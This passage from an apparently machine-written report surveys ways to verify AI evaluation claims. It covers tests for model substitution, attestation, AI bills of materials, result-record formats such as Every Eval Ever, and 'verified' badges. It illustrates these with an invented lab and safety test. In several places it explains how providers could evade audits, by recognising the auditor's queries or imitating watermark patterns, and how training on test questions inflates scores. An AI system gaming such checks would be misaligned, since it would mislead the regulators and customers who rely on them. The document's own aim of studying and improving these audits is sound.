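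The study also covers only one provider and used a single account, so it could not show whether customers elsewhere got different versions. It will become harder to repeat because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

### Testing a service from outside

Without a reliable identifier, a verifier can try to recognise the model from its answers. Most published tests look for substitution, in which a company charges for one model and secretly uses a cheaper one for some or all requests. Substitution would also make a safety claim about the advertised model irrelevant to the customer.

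The main difficulty is that honest companies run the same model in different ways. They may set different temperatures (how randomly the model picks each token), discourage repetition or add default instructions, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The model's weights must be public so that the auditor can run a genuine copy.

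The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the service and has the genuine copy score how surprising each token of the answers is. For each answer the auditor computes

- z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of variances)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives to a token. If an honest company uses unusual settings, the scores of all its answers shift together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. A substitute model tends to leave individual answers that remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers with a score (z) above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers, depending on the model and the kind of request.

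Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. To measure detection, they mixed actual answers from substitute models into genuine ones. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

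The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. This is a serious weakness for safety claims because an earlier release with weaker safety training is a plausible substitute.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is serving the developer's model, even when the model's weights are secret. The test uses obscure factual questions at the edge of what the model knows. The model answers these the same way each time, but other models often answer differently. Consistent mistakes are as useful as correct answers. The auditor collects such questions from the developer's official service and measures how often that service contradicts its own earlier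 answers. The auditor then checks whether the reseller's answers differ from those earlier answers significantly more often than the official service's do.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, the official service's answers differed from the stored answers on 1.3% of the questions, while one reseller's differed on 43.8%. Across 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a cheaper price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 retests of the genuine services or in 28 later retests on a larger pool. With only 44 retests, the average false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%, at 95% confidence. If a reseller substituted cheaper models on only some requests, the test reached 95% detection only when those models answered between 15% and 34% of all requests.

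An audit cost up to $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model added later. These prices exclude collecting the questions, which cost $7.07 for six models. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 services from real resellers on six platforms. They flagged seven, six of which were selling Claude models. They treat a flag as grounds for further investigation, because it shows that the answers differ from the official ones but not why.

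Both teams compared their tests with an older method called model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Fang and colleagues found that when instructions and temperatures varied, this method caught all 60 full substitutions but wrongly flagged 29 of 30 genuine services. Mei and colleagues set its threshold high enough to let genuine services pass, and it then caught none of their 10% substitutions. The substitution rates differ, but both results suggest that the method has trouble distinguishing a change of model from a change of settings.

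### Tests that need the provider's help

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that the provider helps to set up. Many hosted models show users a summary of their reasoning alongside the answer. Before launch, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of words, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later check a published summary using only the key. If the assigned words appear too rarely, the summary probably came from another model.

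At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The main experiments used four small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), so performance on frontier models is unknown. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on one graphics processor but did not give a price per audit.

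The method assumes that the provider uses the add-on as agreed and cannot extract the secret key. It also checks only the summary, so a provider that produced the summary and answer separately could pass even if a different model wrote the answer. Rewriting the summaries lowered average detection to 79%, and in the worst case, imitating the word pattern fooled the auditor 62.9% of the time.

A provider that recognises the auditor's questions could tune its system to give the expected answers in any of these tests. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on questions can catch a provider that has done this. They suggest keeping some questions public, so that others can repeat the check, and others private and regularly replaced. A service would look suspicious if it still passed on the public questions but its answers to the private ones changed.

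The newer tests make an auditor's requests harder to recognise, but not impossible. Mei and colleagues use ordinary user prompts, but they assume that a cheating company chooses at random which requests to answer with a substitute, rather than singling out the auditor's. Fang and colleagues can generate fresh questions cheaply, but state that their method offers no cryptographic security against a reseller that recognises those questions perfectly.

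### Outside tests compared with attestation

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss the alternative of attestation by the provider, who would run the model in an enclave that ties each signed answer to a particular configuration. The table compares this with the outside tests. Its entries on updates follow from how each method works.

| Method | What the provider must do | Developer's own updates | Deliberate deceit |
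|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Nothing, but the weights must be public | Detects many changes of weights, but tolerates many changes of settings | Fails if the provider treats the auditor's requests differently |
| KBF | Nothing, but the developer's official service must be available | Not designed to detect them, because the official service is the reference | Fails if the reseller recognises the questions |
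| Zhang and colleagues' test | Help with setup and use the add-on | Does not count a new version of the same family and size as a substitution | Resists some imitation, but not reliably |
| Attestation | Run the service in enclaves and sign its answers | Detects any change to the attested configuration | Detects it, unless the provider controls the whole attestation system |

As the column on updates shows, substitution tests tolerate changes in instructions and settings to avoid flagging honest companies. This is a problem for safety claims, because a hidden instruction to refuse dangerous requests could be the reason Model M complied with only 12 of 500, and a service that had removed the instruction might still pass as the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis count such instructions as part of the configuration. A substitution test can therefore support the claim that a customer is getting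 Model M's weights, but passing it does not make "12 of 500" a bound claim.

Attestation can detect ordinary updates as well as deceit, but only if the provider cooperates. Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that commercial use would take considerable engineering and a key-management system that AI services do not yet have. They recommend attestation for regulators, whose decisions give providers a reason to conceal changes, and outside tests for researchers who mainly want to know when a model has drifted. That division makes sense, though the researchers would need tests for drift as well as substitution.

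Attestation could also be too sensitive. A harmless software patch would change the attested configuration and unbind Lab L's claim, just as new weights would. Ristea and Mavroudis do not specify which changes matter. If Lab L updated its service every week, someone would have to decide which updates required another run of HazardSet, because the attestation reports would show only that something had changed.

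## Bills of materials for AI systems

If Lab L published a list of everything in its service, a verifier could compare the lists from before and after an update and see which parts had changed. Software suppliers already produce such lists, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). An SBOM is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product, the components inside those, and so on. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients.

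Customers use these bills mainly to respond to newly discovered flaws. If researchers find a security hole in a common compression library, a hospital that holds bills for all its software can search them for the library without asking each supplier. CISA wants bills to be complete enough that a customer who doesn't find the library listed can conclude that the flaw does not affect them.

CISA's list has 17 data fields. Nine describe the bill itself, including its author, date and signature, and eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and hash. The signature and the hash are new since the 2021 edition. If a value is missing, the author should state whether they do not know it or are withholding it.

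The list applies to AI products, but CISA added no fields for them. Its rules also let authors leave out files that are not code, so a bill for a chatbot could name every software library and omit the model's weights. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, which are harder to describe than libraries. A developer may have built a model by retraining or merging other people's models, and a dataset may be a collection of documents that changes every day. Even computing a hash can be difficult for very large collections, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

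### Where CycloneDX and SPDX can hold a test result

Most suppliers write their bills in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX began at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7. OWASP calls a CycloneDX bill that describes a machine-learning model an ML-BOM.

The obvious place for "12 of 500" is a list of performance metrics inside the model's entry:

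- component → modelCard → quantitativeAnalysis → performanceMetrics

Each metric has four optional fields, which Lab L might fill in like this:

- type: "HazardSet 1.2 compliance rate, one attempt"
- value: "2.4"
- slice: left out, because Lab L used the whole test set
- confidenceInterval: "1.4" to "4.1"

The metric has no fields for the scorer, the settings, the test date or the tester, so Lab L has to put these details in the free text of "type". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* does the same in its example "MMLU (5-shot)", a multiple-choice exam in which the model first sees five worked examples. Another developer might write "five-shot MMLU accuracy", and a program comparing the two bills could fail to match the entries even though they describe the same test.

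Other parts of a CycloneDX bill could hold more of the claim. The schema has a single list for datasets "used to train and evaluate the model", so HazardSet could appear there with a note that it is a test set. An outside evaluator could add an annotation, which must have an author, a date and text, and can have its own signature. Citations can record who supplied each piece of information.

A declaration is the closest match to a full evaluation claim. According to Ecma International, it can include claims, evidence, counter-evidence and signatories. But a declaration describes conformance to a standard, so Lab L would first have to write a standard, such as "the model complies with fewer than 3% of HazardSet requests", and then declare that Model M meets it. A reader would still have to decide whether 3% was a sensible limit.

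SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, introduced an AI profile in version 3.0. A model's entry can list metrics as name-value pairs, with a matching field for decision thresholds (the cut-offs at which a classifier labels something positive). A "testedOn" link can connect the model to a dataset that has its own version and hash. But if an entry lists three metrics and three test datasets, the links do not show which metric came from which dataset. SPDX also has a field for rating safety risk as serious, high, medium or low, but no structure for the tests behind the rating.

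| Part of the claim | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's entry, with version and hash | The model's entry, with version and hash |
| Test | Text of the metric's type, and the dataset list | Name of the metric, and the "testedOn" link |
| Test version | The dataset's own entry, if it has one | The linked dataset's entry |
| Settings | No dedicated field | Decision threshold only |
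| Scorer | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Result | The metric's value | The metric's value |
| Date of the test | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Who ran the test | No dedicated field, though a citation or annotation can name a source | No dedicated field, though the record names its creator |

CycloneDX 2.0 may fill some of these gaps. OWASP CycloneDX announced its release for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. Each conclusion in a 2.0 document is meant to include who made it and when, the technique and tool used, the level of confidence, and the location of the evidence. A supplier's conclusion and an auditor's contrary one can appear side by side. The announcement's detailed examples concern software vulnerabilities, so it is unclear how well the design will suit test scores.

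### The G7's minimum elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, a list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. Agencies from all seven G7 countries took part, with Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN leading the work. The list has seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the bill, author's signature, date |
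| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, training methods, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, provenance, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software, hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operational performance |

The model hash could tie a bill to the weights that Lab L tested. But the working group lets authors hash the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two honest authors could give different hashes for the same model. An author without access to the files should enter "unknown", as nearly any customer of a hosted model would have to. The bill's author, who may not be the model's developer, signs it.

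Test results belong in the last cluster, which includes security metrics, such as benchmarks of resistance to manipulation, and operational metrics, such as uptime and response time. The result "12 of 500" might count as a security metric, but no element records who ran the test, when, or under what protocol. A bill can identify HazardSet as an evaluation dataset and link to the developer's own report, where a verifier might find the missing details.

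The group also considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts. It recognised that autonomy mattered for security but left the element out, partly because some countries might deal with autonomy through safety requirements.

### The dispute over what "minimum" means

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 document does not set a minimum, unlike the US government's 2021 list for ordinary software. The G7 describes its elements as "not mandatory". They count 48 elements, although the published clusters contain 50. Some elements, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are so open-ended that organisations would need to agree on a vocabulary before programs could compare the entries. For example, one supplier might write "input filter" while another links to a long policy document. Friedman and Leiserson also object that, unlike the 2021 process, the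 G7 group did not draw on a wide range of stakeholders.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote its document to advise companies on what is "reasonable to expect" in an AI bill of materials. The group left new requirements and implementation details out of scope, and it describes the document as a first step.

Given that aim, the objection that the list is not mandatory is weak. CISA's 2026 list, which replaced the 2021 baseline, creates no new requirements either. Such lists gain force when customers write them into contracts or laws require a bill, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does for software. The objection about vagueness is stronger, because a customer whose contract asks for "security controls" cannot automatically check that the supplier has provided them. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials, so he is comparing the G7's process with one he helped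 run, but the G7's own examples support him on this point.

The memo proposes starting with basic facts that suppliers can easily obtain, such as names, versions, licences, suppliers and a hash or equivalent identifier. Its draft legislation would give an official 540 days to work with industry, academia and civil society to decide the minimum elements. The official would have to consider 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models. Within a further 180 days, government contracts for AI systems would have to require a bill of materials.

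In the meantime, contractors could be required to keep an internal inventory good enough to assess newly discovered risks. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would depend on the contractor's assurance that the inventory exists and is adequate. Their 21 fields also include the origin, lineage, country and processing history of the data, which they describe as hard to standardise, so the proposal has some of the vagueness they criticise in the G7's list.

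The proposal would also record less about test results than the G7's list does. It includes evaluation reports only as linked documents, which a program may not be able to read. It covers datasets used for testing, so a bill could identify the exact version of HazardSet, but Lab L's score would be in the linked report.

### How accurate the bills are

A bill can be correctly formatted and signed but still wrong. Ecma International notes that its standard defines no mechanism for verifying that a bill is accurate or complete. Authors can label a list of components "complete", but that label is only their own claim. CISA also treats accuracy and completeness as separate from what a signature shows, and suggests analysing the finished software for components missing from the bill. This analysis can reveal an unlisted library, but there is no equally simple way to detect an unlisted training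 dataset from a model's weights.

There is little evidence about the accuracy of AI bills in actual use, and Friedman and Leiserson describe the practice as nascent. The official CycloneDX guide shows how easily errors can get in. It gives the model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on the MMLU exam, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. An interval around a score of 58.2 has to contain 58.2. The guide's explanation, "95% ±0.72", suggests that someone mistook the 95% confidence level for the score. For about 14,000 questions, the usual calculation gives

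- 58.2 ± 1.96 × √(58.2 × 41.8 ÷ 14,000) ≈ 58.2 ± 0.8

or roughly 57.4 to 59.0. CycloneDX stores these bounds as text, so software that checks only the format would accept the impossible interval.

The guide also describes a set of performance trade-offs as those of a Qwen3 model but lists them under the identifier for Qwen-7B, an earlier model. A verifier who relied on that entry would attribute one model's weaknesses to another. This is a teaching example, not a supplier's actual bill, but members of the working group responsible for the format's AI features wrote it, so ordinary suppliers will probably make such mistakes at least as often.

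Whoever writes the bill also lacks access to much of the information. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many developers of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Publishers of open models also leave gaps, as Liu and Tsai found with quantised copies. Friedman and Leiserson want bills to state such gaps explicitly, which would at least let customers tell whether a supplier had looked for the missing information.

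### Using a bill to decide what to admit

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that uses an ML-BOM to decide whether a company should let a model into its systems. The developer supplies signed in-toto attestations, tied to the model's hash, that describe the training, including the data, code and settings. The developer also supplies the ML-BOM, which describes the release, including the file format, any embedded code, security scan results, a summary of evaluations and the permissions the model needs.

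The checkpoint then works in four steps:

1. It checks the file format and blocks unsafe ways of loading the model.
2. It verifies any signatures and attestations.
3. It scans the files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk models, it can also use reports from security tools that watch the model's software run.

The result is a decision to allow, quarantine or block the model, with a record of the reasons. In an example by Tan and colleagues, a team downloads a model in a file format that can run code when loaded. The release claims are incomplete and name no signer, so the checkpoint quarantines the model and lists what the supplier must fix. If a trial run in an isolated environment showed the software trying to contact an outside server, the checkpoint could block the model.

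The design gives suppliers a reason to fill in their bills, because missing evidence can keep their models out. It would do less to check a safety claim. The evaluation summary covers minimal checks, such as basic tests that the model still works, and their hashes. A company could require a HazardSet result for every model, and the checkpoint could confirm that Lab L's result file matched its hash. But the checkpoint would not rerun HazardSet, so a false result of "10 of 500" would pass.

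Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably detect a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour set off by a rare trigger. They have not yet published a test of the design, but they plan to try it on known malicious models and measure how often its rules respond, how much delay it causes and how often it flags harmless files.

### What an inventory can show about safety

An accurate bill can help a verifier decide whether an old safety result still applies, since a new model hash means the model's files have changed. If researchers find a backdoor in a public model, the lineage entries identify models derived from it. If a training dataset listed in the bill has the same hash as HazardSet, Model M may have learned from the test questions, and its 2.4% score may be a poor measure of how it handles new ones. This check catches only exact copies, since rewording a single question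 changes the hash.

All these uses depend on knowing what a system contains, but its behaviour also depends on what happens while it runs. Friedman and Leiserson point out that modern systems retrieve outside information, use tools and create temporary agents for particular tasks, so a bill of materials cannot fully capture a system's behaviour at a given moment. If two companies ran Model M with identical components but only one let it search the web, that company might get dangerous answers that the other never saw. A regulator comparing the two would need test results from both, with enough detail about each test to know whether the results were comparable.

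## Machine-readable records of evaluation results

LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the evaluation harness, the program that puts the questions to a model and scores its answers. A regulator who saw a score of 63.7 for one company's product and 48.8 for another's could conclude that the first was far more capable, even if both products used the same model.

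A result record is a machine-readable file that lists an evaluation's scores and the conditions under which the evaluator obtained them. If both scores had come with such records, a program could have detected that the harnesses differed and alerted the regulator.

### How one benchmark gives several scores

Sometimes the difference is only arithmetic. Perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on the total surprisal of a passage, but evaluators divide that total by different things:

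- per token: exp(total surprisal ÷ number of tokens)
- per word: exp(total surprisal ÷ number of words)

Perplexity, where lower is better, can be calculated per token or per word, and the choice affects how models compare. On the same text, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama-2-7B, and 10.86 and 12.29 for OPT-6.7B. OPT's perplexity is almost double Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word, because Llama's tokenizer cuts the text into more pieces. Papers often don't specify whether their figures are per token or per word.

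Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of tests, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, they could not compare scores because the rerun drew different examples. It followed the same recipe, but the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, each scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with the randomness in how models pick words. Someone who saw only the average scores could not have told these causes apart.

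An AI agent's result also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the tools it uses to carry out tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one scaffold gave higher accuracy than another with one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus but lower accuracy with a different version. A hazard test that used only one scaffold could therefore understate what the model can do with another.

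### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever is both a common format for result records and a public repository of them. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a collaboration of researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 commented informally. Each record covers one evaluation run of one model, in up to five blocks:

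- **Source:** who ran the test, how they are related to the model's developer, and whether the numbers come from a test run or a published document.
- **Model:** its name and developer, and the service or software through which the evaluator used it.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the number of attempts and similar choices.
- **Results:** each score, its scale and uncertainty, and whether a higher or lower value is better.
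- **Individual answers:** an optional second file with an entry for each question.

The table shows how Lab L could write "12 of 500" in version 0.2.2 of the format.

| Part of the claim | Field | Invented value | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | source_metadata: source_organization_name | Lab L | Yes |
| Claimant's role | source_metadata: evaluator_relationship | first_party | Yes |
| Origin of the numbers | source_metadata: source_type | evaluation_run | Yes |
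| System | model_info: id | lab-l/model-m-2026-03-02 | Yes |
| Testing program | eval_library | hazard-runner, with its version | Yes |
| Test and version | evaluation_name | HazardSet 1.2 | Yes |
| Test data | source_data | other (a private dataset) | Yes |
| Meaning of the score | metric_config | Share of requests, lower is better | Yes |
| Scorer | metric_config: llm_scoring | The second model and its instructions | No |
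| Settings | generation_config | One attempt per request, no added instructions | No |
| Result | score_details: score | 0.024 | Yes |
| Uncertainty | score_details: uncertainty | Standard error 0.0068 | No |
| Date of the test | evaluation_timestamp | 9 March 2026 | No |
| Date of the record | retrieved_timestamp | 1773100800 (10 March 2026, in seconds since 1970) | Yes |
| Individual answers | detailed_evaluation_results | Location and checksum of a file with 500 answers | No |

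Two more required fields hold the format's version and an identifier for the run.

The format has fields for the scorer, the settings and the test date, which CycloneDX 1.7 and SPDX 3.0 lack. But Lab L could leave all three out and still have a valid record. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

The format identifies the model by name. Lab L could put a hash of the weights, or a note that the content filter was off, in a field for additional details, but differences in wording would cause the same matching problem as in CycloneDX.

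### What the repository holds and what is missing

The Every Eval Ever repository has about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The results came in 31 formats. The project's software converts logs from three common evaluation harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI), and volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so most records were probably taken from papers rather than run logs.

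A validator checks that each new record has the required fields and the right data types, but it cannot check whether a score is true. The maintainers never edit a record after accepting it, and they publish corrections and retractions separately. If two sources conflict, they keep both records, as with the two scores for LLaMA 65B.

Most records lack the details that would explain such a disagreement. Batzner and colleagues found that more than 98% of results do not identify the service that ran the model. When they averaged across the 31 formats, weighting each equally, only 23% of records gave the temperature and only 30% gave the number of samples used for the uncertainty estimate.

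Inconsistent names are also a problem. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs). In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer predicted the same problem with organisation names, because contributors type them as free text.

### What Evaluation Cards add for readers

Few customers or regulators will read raw records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that turns these records into pages about each model and benchmark. The site combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models from other sources. Reuel and colleagues based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

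The site matches different spellings of a name and traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, turns out to be an accuracy score on the advanced section of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The site then adds four signals:

- **Reproducibility** lists missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test.
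- **Completeness** gives the share of 28 documentation fields that have an entry.
- **Provenance** identifies who reported the score, and whether that was the developer or someone else.
- **Comparability** warns when scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%.

Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary. For example, when the technical view lists "temperature" as missing, readers of the summary learn that nobody documented how the evaluator prompted the model. The site does not grade developers or set a pass mark.

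Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the evaluation. None of the combinations involving agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In the 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records included 16.6% of them on average.

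These figures measure only what reached the database. For example, a developer may have given the temperature in a footnote that the converter missed. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps come from public reporting and would appear on any site that used the same sources. Their argument is fair for machine-readable reporting, but it does not show that developers kept the settings secret.

The completeness figure is harder to interpret because it reflects both poor documentation and the limits of the site's sources. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields filled in, or 10.7%. The site had found matching descriptions for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so it probably had none for the median benchmark. Some fields, such as a link to a plan registered before the test, were empty for every benchmark.

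For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) showed a gap above the 5% threshold. Disagreement was therefore common where results could be compared, but these cases are too few and too unlike the rest to show how many single-source scores would fail a check.

The threshold is also crude for safety claims because it ignores chance variation and the size of the score. If it means five percentage points, a university could repeat HazardSet and get 30 of 500, or 6%, without the gap from Lab L's 2.4% triggering a warning. That rate would be more than double Lab L's, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

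Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results and 15.1% of agent benchmark results. The low safety figure is encouraging, but the data include only results that someone submitted or the site's software collected, so a developer's private hazard test would appear only if the developer published it.

### Releasing every answer

Every Eval Ever makes the file of individual answers optional. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft Research Asia and four other institutions argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that publishing item-level data should be the norm. This data consists of each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score. Evaluators already produce it in every run and usually discard it after computing the average. The researchers built a public archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7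 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

They used it to look for faulty questions. For each question they calculated

- r = correlation between models' scores on that question and their total scores on all the others

A good question has a high r, because models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right. A value near zero or below suggests an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a smaller share of weak questions than the original, but some remained despite expert review. The two analyses used different sets of models, which could account for part of the improvement.

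Another test, bAbI Task 15, is supposed to measure basic deduction. A model reads which animals fear which, then answers a question such as what a particular wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by how models had performed on them, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name, and an average could not have revealed this.

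With Lab L's file, a verifier could reread the 488 answers that the scorer labelled "refused" and look for any that gave partial help. They could also rescore everything with a stricter scorer, without access to Model M.

The most common objection to making the questions public is contamination: developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, making later scores too high. The OpenEval team replies that a public list helps developers remove the questions from training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected cheating. The first benefit depends on developers wanting to remove them. The team's practical suggestions are more convincing, namely that evaluators could hold some questions back, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a fixed delay.

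Another objection is the extra work. The team points out that evaluators already have the model's answers, so they would not need to run it again, but acknowledges that converting, checking and storing the data would take effort.

Neither reply addresses hazardous content. The 12 answers in which Model M complied might include working instructions for a weapon, and the requests themselves might give someone harmful ideas. Delaying publication would not make either safe to release. Restricting access to verified researchers would help. The team also calls for release only "whenever legally and ethically feasible", which would let Lab L withhold the file.

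Every Eval Ever partly avoids this problem because its main record can include a checksum (a hash used to detect changes) for the file of answers. If Lab L published the record but kept the file private, an auditor could later confirm that the file Lab L handed over was the one it had recorded in March. The public repository does not suit this arrangement well, because its validator checks that every file mentioned in a record is present, and each entry in the file must contain the original question.

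### Which records carry a signature

No leading AI laboratory appears to publish signed evaluation results, which fits Ansari's finding that major cloud and AI vendors leave theirs unsigned. The published fields of Every Eval Ever also lack a signature. The checksum is no substitute, because someone could replace it along with the file of answers.

The in-toto framework has a predicate for test results, which a producer can place in a signed statement. The security company Xygeni lists the predicate at version 0.1. The framework defines the predicate's fields as an overall result, the configuration, a web link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning.

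This format suits ordinary software tests, which usually either pass or fail. Lab L could use it by treating each request as a test, listing 488 under "passed" and 12 under "failed". Anyone could count the entries, and labels such as "request 17" would not reveal the hazardous text. But the format has no field for a numerical score, so a perplexity of 5.47 would have to go into the result as text. The scorer and the number of attempts would have to be in the configuration files.

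At least two evaluation tools already produce signed records. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a tool from a software company that attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. Every run produces a signed in-toto statement that identifies:

- the experiment, and the test set and its version
- the build of the system under test, and the model's name
- the kinds of attack
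- the version of each scorer and of its marking instructions
- the final report, by hash

The signed bundle also contains the outcome of each attempt and the origin of each test item, so it covers more of an evaluation claim than in-toto's own predicate does. Akka tells customers to give the bundle to auditors as proof that the run happened. But the customer signs it with the key it already uses for its software releases, so the audited organisation is signing evidence about itself. To accept that the run happened, an auditor still has to trust whoever controls the key and the testing software.

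The other tool, insideLLMs, works on a finished run. According to insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation*, one command creates attestations for the run's files, a second signs them through Sigstore and a third checks the signatures. The check can also require a particular signer, and users can add a receipt from a transparency log. The documentation recommends comparing each new run with an earlier one and stopping a release if the model's behaviour has changed. This comparison mainly helps developers, although an outsider could check the same signatures.

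Both tools show that signing a result record is technically easy. Neither set of documentation reports how many organisations use it.

### What a "verified" mark certifies

Most people will see a badge next to a score and never check a signature. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which gathers scores from model pages into a leaderboard for each benchmark. Anyone can propose a score for any model, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). The site records who added or changed each score. A model's owner can reject proposals and hide results, which makes selective reporting possible.

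A submission needs only the benchmark, the task and the score. The exact version of the test set, the date and any notes on settings are optional. The EvalEval Coalition's converter creates these short files from Every Eval Ever records and links each one to its full record. Before submitting, it checks the model's page for existing scores and flags conflicts for a person to review.

Hugging Face and the EvalEval Coalition both mark some results as verified, but on different grounds. The first three rows of the table come from Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, and the last comes from the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*.

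| Mark | Condition | Whom the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face "verified" | The test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, and a valid token confirms this | Hugging Face, and whoever set up the run |
| Hugging Face "community" | Someone has proposed the score, and the model's owner has not yet accepted it | The person who proposed it |
| Hugging Face "source" | The entry links to logs or another source | Whoever produced the linked material |
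| EvalEval checkmark | The data came through the organisation's own Hugging Face account | The organisation |

The EvalEval checkmark shows only who made the claim. A false "10 of 500" would qualify if Lab L submitted it from its own account. The coalition accurately describes the mark as a sign that the numbers come "straight from the source", but a hurried reader could easily take "verified" to mean that someone had repeated the test.

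Hugging Face's badge is stronger evidence because it concerns the run itself. Lab L could not earn it by typing a number into a file. The arrangement resembles a hosted build platform, where a service outside the developer's direct control produces the record. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes these results as "independently verified", but the published condition, which specifies where the test ran and with what software, does not require that someone other than the model's owner started it.

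The token's meaning has also changed. Hugging Face's *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results* describes an earlier system in which the token marked scores from the company's own automatic evaluator. A reader who finds an old score with a token would need to know which system issued the token.

For now, Hugging Face has to approve each benchmark before it can have a leaderboard. The examples in its guide to submitting results (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K) test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Lab L could seek a verified badge for Model M's score on one of these benchmarks, but not for its HazardSet result of "12 of 500" unless Hugging Face first approved HazardSet.

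## Standard formats for individual findings

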